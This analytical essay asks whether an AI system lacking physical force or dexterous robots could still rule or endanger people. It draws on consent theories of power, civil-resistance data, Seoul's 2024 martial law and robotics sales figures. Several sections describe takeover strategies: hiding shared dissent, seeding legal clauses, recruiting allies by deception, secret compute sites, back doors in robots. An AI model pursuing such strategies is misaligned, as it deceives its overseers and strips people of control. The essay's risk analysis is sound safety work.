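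The Scottish philosopher David Hume made the argument more precise two centuries later in *Of the First Principles of Government*. He argued that because the governed always outnumber their governors, "Force is always on the side of the governed", and rulers have only opinion to support them. A Roman emperor might drive his subjects like animals, but he had to lead his guards by their opinion. To the objection that people obey from fear, Hume replied that one man's strength doesn't reach far, and the rest of a tyrant's power depends on what people believe or what they presume others believe.

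Hannah Arendt (1969), in *Reflections on Violence*, separated power from violence, two things that Weber's definition joins. She used "power" to mean people acting together, which requires many of them, whereas a few people can commit violence if they have weapons. Governments always have far better weapons than rebels, but this advantage lasts only while soldiers are willing to use them. In the Hungarian revolution of 1956, weapons sometimes passed to the rebels within hours.

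Arendt accepted that violence can defeat consent. She wrote that it can always destroy power, and her example was Czechoslovakia, where Soviet tanks had faced unarmed resistance the year before. But she added that an invader will quickly look for local people to govern for him, because ruling by violence alone is so difficult.

The American political scientist Gene Sharp turned these ideas into advice for protesters. In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, Sharp (1990) listed six things a ruler needs and can get only from the society he rules: authority; people who help him; their skills; habits and beliefs that favour obedience; property; and the ability to punish. Police can punish everyone else, but something other than punishment has to keep the police loyal. If enough people withhold their help for long enough, the rulers lose their power. Sharp added that this takes organisation,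 because a united ruling group can deal with isolated subjects one by one.

The social scientist Brian Martin admires Sharp's theory as a tool for activists but thinks it makes withdrawing consent look too simple. Workers could in principle leave a factory and set up their own elsewhere, but if they did so on someone else's land, the police would evict them, and the company would hire new workers. In a bureaucracy, almost everyone has both superiors and subordinates, so it is hard to say who the ruler is. Martin concludes that the theory works best when there is an obvious oppressor, which a hidden AI system would not be.

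### What happens when people refuse

If power always came down to force, unarmed movements should lose to governments with armies. Stephan and Chenoweth, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), tested this prediction on 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which aimed to overthrow a government, end a foreign occupation or win independence for a territory. They took the non-violent campaigns from earlier research, asking experts to check the list, and the violent ones mainly from databases of civil wars. They counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the result.

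Non-violent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 26% for violent ones. Chenoweth later extended the data to 2019 and found that non-violent campaigns still succeeded more often, but that both kinds had begun to fail more often.

| Campaigns | Non-violent successes | Violent successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 to 2006 | 53% | 26% |
| 1900 to 2019, finished campaigns only | 51% | 26% |
| Since 2010 | Under 34% | 8% |

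Stephan and Chenoweth offer two explanations for the gap. More people will join a movement that doesn't ask them to fight, and a government that shoots unarmed people may lose supporters, including some of its own soldiers. Among campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, large-scale disobedience in the security forces more than quadrupled the chance of success. Such disobedience occurred in 52% of the successful non-violent campaigns and 32% of the successful violent ones. But the researchers were surprised to find no statistically significant evidence that peaceful methods made it more likely.

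Stephan and Chenoweth also admit that the data are biased. A peaceful movement that the police crush in its first week may never be recorded, so the true success rate is probably lower than 53%. People might also choose peaceful protest mainly where the government looks likely to give way. Chenoweth (2020) replies in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* that the advantage of peaceful protest remains after allowing for the type of regime, its military strength and its use of repression.

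She attributes the recent decline mostly to the movements themselves. Average peak participation in non-violent campaigns fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010, and campaigns relied too much on demonstrations and too little on strikes. Governments have also learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence. *Can nonviolent resistance survive COVID-19?* (Chenoweth, 2022) reported the lowest success rates in more than a century. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab estimates that about 90% of mass movements for democracy since 2010 have been defeated. *Mass Protests That Led to Regime Change Had Their Heyday* (Ida Rudolfsen and Marianne Dahl, allAfrica, 2026) places that heyday between 1980 and 2011, although protesters in Madagascar drove out their president as recently as October 2025.

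These figures count against the simple force view, since unarmed people have beaten armed governments many times, but they don't show that public opinion is enough. Even in the full record, a third of non-violent campaigns failed outright. In 2011 the Syrian government answered peaceful protest with its army, and Bahrain's monarchy crushed a movement with Saudi troops present. The opinions that matter most seem to be those of the people who carry weapons, as Hume's remark about the emperor's guards implies.

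### Six hours in Seoul

Late on 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of siding with North Korea. A military decree banned political activity, including the Assembly's, and put the media under army control. Police closed the gates of the Assembly building, and special forces arrived by helicopter.

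The constitution obliges the president to end martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demand it, so both sides raced to the chamber. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, streamed himself climbing the fence and asked the public to come. Thousands did, and some of them stood in front of military vehicles. Staff piled furniture against the doors while soldiers broke in through the windows. At about one in the morning, 190 members, 18 of them from Yoon's own party, voted to end martial law, and nobody voted against. The soldiers began to withdraw. Yoon agreed to end it at about half past four, six hours after his announcement.

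The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag Assembly members out, and that he did not do so. In April 2025 the Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office. It found that the Assembly had been able to vote because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police did their work half-heartedly.

Armed soldiers failed to stop unarmed legislators from voting, as the consent view would predict. But a defender of the force view could fairly say that the vote counted only because the soldiers let it, since a determined unit could have cleared the chamber in minutes. The constitution made it easier for the soldiers to leave. The president who sent them to the Assembly had the legal power to declare martial law, and the vote gave them an equally legal reason to go. The broadcasts helped too, because soldiers, politicians and protesters could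 all see that others were refusing.

### An AI that nobody has to obey

On the force view, an AI system with no force of its own would rule only until the first serious refusal. A minister could ignore its advice, the owner of its computers could switch it off, and a government could freeze its money. This argument is strong as long as someone with the authority to do these things wants to. An employee who switched the system off against the owner's wishes would lose her job, and a stranger who broke into the data centre would meet the police. If the system had influence over the owner and the government, the state would use its force to stop others from switching the system off.

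On the consent view, an AI system without physical force has better prospects of gaining power, because no ruler has ever had much force of his own. Sharp's six sources of power suggest where such a system would and wouldn't depend on people.

| What a ruler needs | Where an AI system could get it |
|---|---|
| Authority | Only from offices and people whom others already accept |
| Helpers | Partly from software, which can replace clerks but not police officers |
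| Skills and knowledge | Largely from itself |
| Habits and beliefs that favour obedience | Partly from persuasion and long use |
| Property | Only through legal owners |
| The ability to punish | Only through employers, courts and police |

People can't resist an AI system by withdrawing help it doesn't need. For the same reason, strikes would lose their effect if AI did most of the work. But the system would still need others to supply authority and punishment.

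Hume thought a rich group with no share in government could stay out of power for centuries because the public would not think it had a right to rule, whereas a group with even a small constitutional share could gradually expand it, as the House of Commons had. By that reasoning, a law requiring ministers to consult an AI system could be more dangerous than letting the system control a large fortune. Albania's AI "minister" has only a title, but even a minor legal role would give it authority that it could expand.

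### When refusal becomes common knowledge

An AI system whose power rested on opinion alone could survive being unpopular as long as people didn't discover that they all wanted to refuse. Suppose ten clerks at a land registry receive an order to transfer a village's common land to a company. All ten think the order is wrong. A clerk who refuses alone will lose her job, but if all ten refuse, the order will lapse. Each will refuse only if she is at least 80% sure the other nine will too.

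A clerk who thinks each of her nine colleagues is 95% likely to refuse, independently of the rest, will put the chance that all nine refuse at 0.95⁹, or about 63%. She signs, the others do too, and the company gets the land although nobody in the office wanted it to.

Now suppose each clerk privately receives a letter saying that all ten oppose the order. Every clerk now knows the truth, but a clerk who thinks hers is the only letter will expect her colleagues to sign out of fear, so she will sign too. If someone instead reads the letter aloud at a staff meeting, each clerk hears it, sees the others hear it, and knows that they have seen her. The fact is then common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The clerks may still lose their nerve, but each now has good reason to expect the others to refuse.

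An AI system that carried most of a country's messages would not have to persuade people that it ruled well, because it could let each person complain to it in private while making everyone else seem content. Arendt observed that regimes without real support have lasted a long time because nobody tested them. In France in 1968, a student protest about universities exposed the weakness of the whole government almost by accident.

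Such accidents would be hard for an AI system to prevent. People in a crowded square can see how many others came, and they can draw similar conclusions from empty shops or a lost election. They can also talk face to face. The system might have to stop only the first few dozen people from finding each other, but it would have to keep doing so year after year, and one public failure could undo its earlier efforts.

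Even common knowledge doesn't always bring a ruler down. In Venezuela, the opposition's published tallies made Maduro's election defeat common knowledge in 2024, but the security forces stayed loyal and kept him in office until American forces seized him in January 2026.

### Would the police work for it?

An AI system that controlled the law might not need police who were knowingly loyal to it, as Maduro's were to him. Police officers in most countries enforce whatever parliament has passed without asking who drafted it. If a system wrote the bills, advised the ministers and chose the candidates for the courts, officers would evict, arrest and fine people on its behalf while believing, correctly, that they were upholding the law. They would be obeying for Weber's third reason, belief in properly made rules.

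The events in Seoul show how much could depend on a constitution's wording. If South Korea's constitution had required a court to review a vote against martial law before it took effect, the soldiers would have had a lawful reason to stay, and the commander who held back would have found it harder to justify his decision. An AI system could propose such a clause years in advance as a sensible safeguard against hasty votes.

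But police can enforce a law only against a minority. Most countries have a few officers for every thousand people, while even the smaller campaigns since 2010 brought out an average of 13 people per thousand at their peak. In 1990 the British government extended a new local tax, the poll tax, from Scotland to England and Wales. The tax was valid law, the courts enforced it and no police force mutinied, but millions of people did not pay, and in 1991 the government announced that it would abolish the tax.

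The British who refused to pay the tax knew which government to blame. Arendt described bureaucracy as "rule by Nobody", in which no one can be held responsible for what is done, and for that reason called it the most tyrannical kind of government. An AI system behind several ministries would fit her description. People might defeat one of its taxes, as the British did, but leave the system that designed it in place. Arendt also thought that rule by Nobody was among the strongest causes of the unrest of the 1960s, so people might still protest even if they didn't know the system was responsible.

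If the system's role became known, police officers would have to decide whether a law that no person had really made was still their country's law. Some would go on enforcing it from habit, or because the alternative looked like chaos. Others would refuse, and the system would have no way to make them. Arendt thought only an army of robot soldiers could free a ruler from this dependence on other people's opinion.

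## Does slow progress in robotics keep humanity safe?

An AI system's computers wear out and need a constant supply of electricity, so it depends on people to make chips, replace broken servers and repair power lines. If no robot can do this work, people seem able to stop the system by refusing to do it. A system that killed them would soon stop running, and one that tried to rule them would still need their help every day.

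The journalist Timothy B. Lee has defended this argument in his newsletter, Understanding AI. He wrote in 2023 that few if any robots had the dexterity to fix power cables or replace failing servers. He accepts that intelligence would help an AI system take over the world, but thinks it would also need workers, infrastructure and raw materials, and would start with none of them. One of his readers argued similarly that the Europeans who conquered the Americas were no cleverer than the people they met, but had brought cannons, muskets and diseases. The reader added that without any tools, the Europeans would have needed decades to make a gun.

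Lee also doubts that AI could get around this quickly. In another Understanding AI discussion, he argued that a million AI systems thinking 100 times as fast as people could soon design a rocket, but somebody would still have to build and test it. A reader objected that engineers put up new kinds of skyscraper without first watching prototypes collapse, so an AI system could learn from past tests instead of running its own. That works where good records exist, as they do for skyscrapers after more than a century of construction, but nobody has comparable records of robots repairing buried cables.

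### Robots in late 2026

Factories had about 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. That is roughly one for every 700 workers in the world. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots that year, 59% of them in China, and the federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. Most industrial robots are arms that repeat a programmed movement in one place, so they could not repair a power line.

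Humanoid robots matter more here, because they could in principle use tools and buildings made for people. The federation counted about 7,000 sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use. Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) reports that the federation's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, said many were not doing productive work. Research institutions had bought some, and companies were using others to collect data for training AI. Carmakers were testing a few, or a few dozen, in their plants.

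Shipments of humanoid robots have risen sharply in 2026, though estimates of the total differ. For the first half of the year, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives two worldwide estimates, 19,100 and just over 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped more than 30,000. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) cites a count of nearly 25,000 by the research firm IDC. Counterpoint Research, which produced the 22,000 figure, estimates that more than 38,000 were shipped in the first nine months, according to *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (Infox.ru, 2026).

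Forecasts also differ. Morgan Stanley raised its estimate of China's 2026 shipments of humanoid robots from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*), and Counterpoint's figures suggest that the new estimate is about right. Bank of America expects 90,000 worldwide in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030. To reach 90,000, manufacturers would have to ship about 52,000 in the last three months of 2026, more than three times as many as Counterpoint counted in the previous three.

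Sales figures don't measure how well the robots work. The federation itself says, in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), that most humanoids do specialised jobs and often need a person to operate them remotely. It adds that they will not become practical everyday tools without more robust manipulation, better safety standards and lower costs. A robot that could go to an unfamiliar substation and repair it without help therefore still seems some way off.

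Remote operation also gives a reason for caution. If a person can steer a robot through a task, the robot's body is good enough for that task and it lacks only control. Better AI might supply that control much faster than factories could design and build new hands.

### What dependence protects

An AI system that depends on human labour has a strong reason not to exterminate people. If everyone died tomorrow, power grids would probably fail within days or weeks for lack of operators and fuel, and most data centres would stop soon afterwards. For this reason, Vermeer's team at RAND listed the ability to operate without human support among the things an AI system would need in order to kill everyone.

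This protection works only if the system needs to keep running, and one whose only goal was everyone's death would not. It also covers only the people whose work the system needs. If 500 million workers could run all the industries it depended on, it would have no practical reason to keep the other 7.5 billion people alive, although it could hardly kill them without turning the workers against it.

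An AI system might also need less of the economy than people do. A single site with solar panels, batteries and spare parts might keep it running for years. Making new chips would be much harder, because it requires a long chain of specialised suppliers. A system that could wait would presumably keep people alive until it had robots that could do that work.

AI's dependence on human workers gives much less protection against a system whose goal is to rule people. The people who keep AI running already do so without any persuasion. A technician replaces a server because her employer pays her, and the employer pays her because customers want AI. She doesn't know what the server is computing, so she would do the same work even if the system running on it had gained control of a finance ministry.

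Lee's readers gave other examples. One said he could earn money from remote jobs and use it to hire people in cities he would never visit, and that an AI system could do the same. Another pointed out that Amazon warehouse workers pack the items a computer assigns them, and that drivers follow the route on their phones. An AI system that subverted this software could delay some people on their way to a meeting or a polling station.

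Lee replied that he had trouble seeing how anyone gets from traffic jams to taking over the world. The reader answered that it depends on what "taking over" means. Lee then agreed that AI might well affect politics in unpredictable ways, but called this a very different claim from human extinction. He is right, but the distinction also limits his argument, because robots' clumsiness is good evidence against extinction but does little to stop an AI system that can give people instructions.

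Workers could still use their veto, but they would have to refuse together, because an employer can replace a single technician who walks out. They would also have to know what they were refusing. Many governments already restrict strikes in electricity supply, and a government under an AI system's influence could extend the restrictions to data centres.

### Can an AI without a body be dangerous?

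Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, answers this objection in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He asks readers to imagine a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and that we should therefore worry about a large population of AI systems.

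Karnofsky supposes that someone develops an AI system around 2036 that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. He estimates that its developer could use the computers that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That would be equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to pay for more copies.

The AI copies could make money through research and trading. They could recruit human allies by deception, by threats, or by honestly promising to treat them well later. They could also operate robots and military equipment remotely. People could attack or switch off the servers the copies run on, so Karnofsky expects them to want an "AI headquarters", a site where they could work safely. A human ally could own it on paper, which would make it hard for the authorities to detect. Alternatively, the copies could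 use a company's own data centre while appearing to do the company's work.

Lee knew this essay but did not accept that AI systems would develop enough military equipment to overpower civilisation. He imagined an AI system with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers. In most rich countries it would need a permit for a large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Its staff would work out that they were building killer robots, and some would tell the government. On a deserted island it would first have to build a port and an airport, and the deliveries would attract attention. Small secret workshops could make small arms, but not the heavy weapons needed for a world war.

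Lee is more convincing than Karnofsky about a secret army. But Karnofsky needs the army only because he defines defeat as death, slavery or forcible confinement, and explicitly excludes subtle manipulation. An AI system whose only goal was to rule could stop after getting the money and the allies, without building an army, so officials who inspected its factories would find nothing unusual.

Lee also argues that an AI system would struggle to persuade people, because people are easiest to persuade face to face and by someone they trust, while an AI system starts with no friends and can't meet anyone. He expects that if a stranger began asking a company's staff oddly specific questions, the company would notice and tell them to stop answering. These objections have weakened since he made them in 2023. AI systems have beaten champion debaters at persuading people in text conversations, though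 only strangers, and staff now expect questions from the AI assistant their company installed.

### Why clumsy robots might make ruling more attractive

Slow progress in robotics could even give an AI system a reason to rule people, by keeping it in what Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone", where it can control people and still has a use for them. Bales leaves open whether any system would fall into that zone, but suggests that one could if it were strong in the respects that matter for seizing power but weak in others, and so still benefited from human labour. A system that could outwit politicians but couldn't do manual work would fit this description, and it would stay in the zone longer if robots improved slowly.

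An AI system with no robots of its own would have to rely mostly on trade, at least at first, so the people working for it might be well paid. They could still be disempowered if they had no say in what they were working towards.

It is uncertain what would happen once the system no longer needed human workers. Bales suggests that disempowerment might be temporary, because a system with nothing to gain or fear from people might leave them alone, particularly if its goals were limited. But he notes that a system with no use for people would have one less reason to avoid harming them. Even a system that ignored them could change the world in ways that put them at risk.

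### When the protection runs out

An AI system might also use its influence to end its dependence on people. It would first gain money and power while people still did the physical work, then get those people to build robots that could replace them. Daniel Kokotajlo described such a process in a September 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez.

Kokotajlo expects superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, to start by using the human economy. It would pay millions of people to build factories in special economic zones. Many would have no construction experience, so it would watch through their phones and tell them where each part went. The companies running the AI would buy or partner with car factories and convert them to make robots, which use components and materials similar to those in cars. The robots, including humanoids, mining machines and construction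 robots, would help build more factories. Kokotajlo expects this to end by default in human extinction, because AI could pursue its goals better without people.

How long this would take depends on how fast the number of robots grows. Going from 1 million capable robots to 1 billion takes about ten doublings. A billion robots working 144 hours a week could work as many hours as 3.6 billion people working 40, roughly the world's workforce.

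| Pace of growth | Time to double | Time from 1 million to 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots in 2025, up 9% in a year | 8 years | 80 years |
| Bank of America's forecast for humanoid sales, if the pace continued | 13 months | 11 years |
| Faster conversion of factories (invented figure) | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's upper limit of a few weeks, taken as four | 4 weeks | 9 months |

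Kokotajlo bases his limit on grass, which can double in a few weeks using sunlight and a little water, and infers that a collection of machines could in principle do the same. That shows only that physics allows it. Evolution took billions of years to produce grass, and no one has built a factory that can copy itself. Wartime conversions are a better guide to the early stages. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in 1941, and even with a government at war paying for it, the plant didn't reach its peak of about one aircraft an hour until 1944. Superintelligent AI would make fewer mistakes than Ford did, but it would still have to wait for machine tools, motors and concrete.

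The last row is probably far too fast for the first few years, while the first row is too slow if AI can learn to control robots well. An AI system also wouldn't have to replace every worker to do without people, since it would need only the industries that supplied it.

An AI might have little need to push for more robots, because governments and companies already want them. China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 aims to direct AI research towards physical uses such as robots, according to Global Times' *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). An AI adviser that recommended a subsidy for robot makers would be giving the same advice as many human advisers. Lee's suspicious factory workers would have nothing unusual to report if they were openly building machines to stack shelves and care for the elderly.

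Karnofsky suggests in his essay that a system might later take control of these machines through hidden back doors. People could build these into large numbers of robots, either knowingly or without realising it. Two Chinese companies, Agibot and Unitree, already have about three quarters of the humanoid market, so a flaw in their software could affect most of the world's humanoids.

### Would a long wait help?

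If robots take decades to replace people, people will have much more time to notice a takeover and respond. Until then, they will also have more bargaining power, because they can still stop work. Robots are harder to hide than software, since someone has to build the factories, ship the parts and connect the power.

Lee wants to use this time to keep AI out of weapons and key infrastructure, which he thinks makes more sense than trying to prevent anyone from creating a hostile AI. One of his readers would go further and ban robots with human-level dexterity, so that computers would always need people to maintain them. Another thought it would be enough to ban control of repair robots over the internet, and said it would still be economical to have an on-site operator supervise up to ten of them. The first reader replied that inspectors can see whether a robot has skilful hands but can't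 easily tell whether it has a wireless connection.

That is a good reason to prefer the ban, but a ban would mean giving up much of what robots could contribute in hospitals, on farms and on building sites. It would also have to apply in every country, because any country that broke it would gain an advantage. China, which accounts for nearly all the humanoids sold, has made robots part of its plan for economic growth.

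Karnofsky is less hopeful about noticing in time. He expects some warning signs, but compares a takeover to a civil war, in which people can quickly start fighting once they see a chance of winning. AI systems waiting for such a chance would mostly behave well until then. Counting robots would not show which of them had hidden back doors, and the counts are unreliable. The highest estimate for the first half of 2026 was more than 50% higher than the lowest.

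A long wait for dexterous robots would also help an AI system that ruled by influence. It would have more years to get people who relied on its advice into positions of authority, and engineers who knew how to manage without it would retire. A government that depended on the system might even seek its advice on whether to ban dexterous robots.

Slow progress in robotics is a good reason to expect that AI will not kill everyone in the next few years, but it does little to show that AI could not rule people. How much the delay helps depends on what people do while AI still needs their work. For example, a law keeping human engineers in charge of power stations would be easier to pass while the engineers could still threaten to strike.
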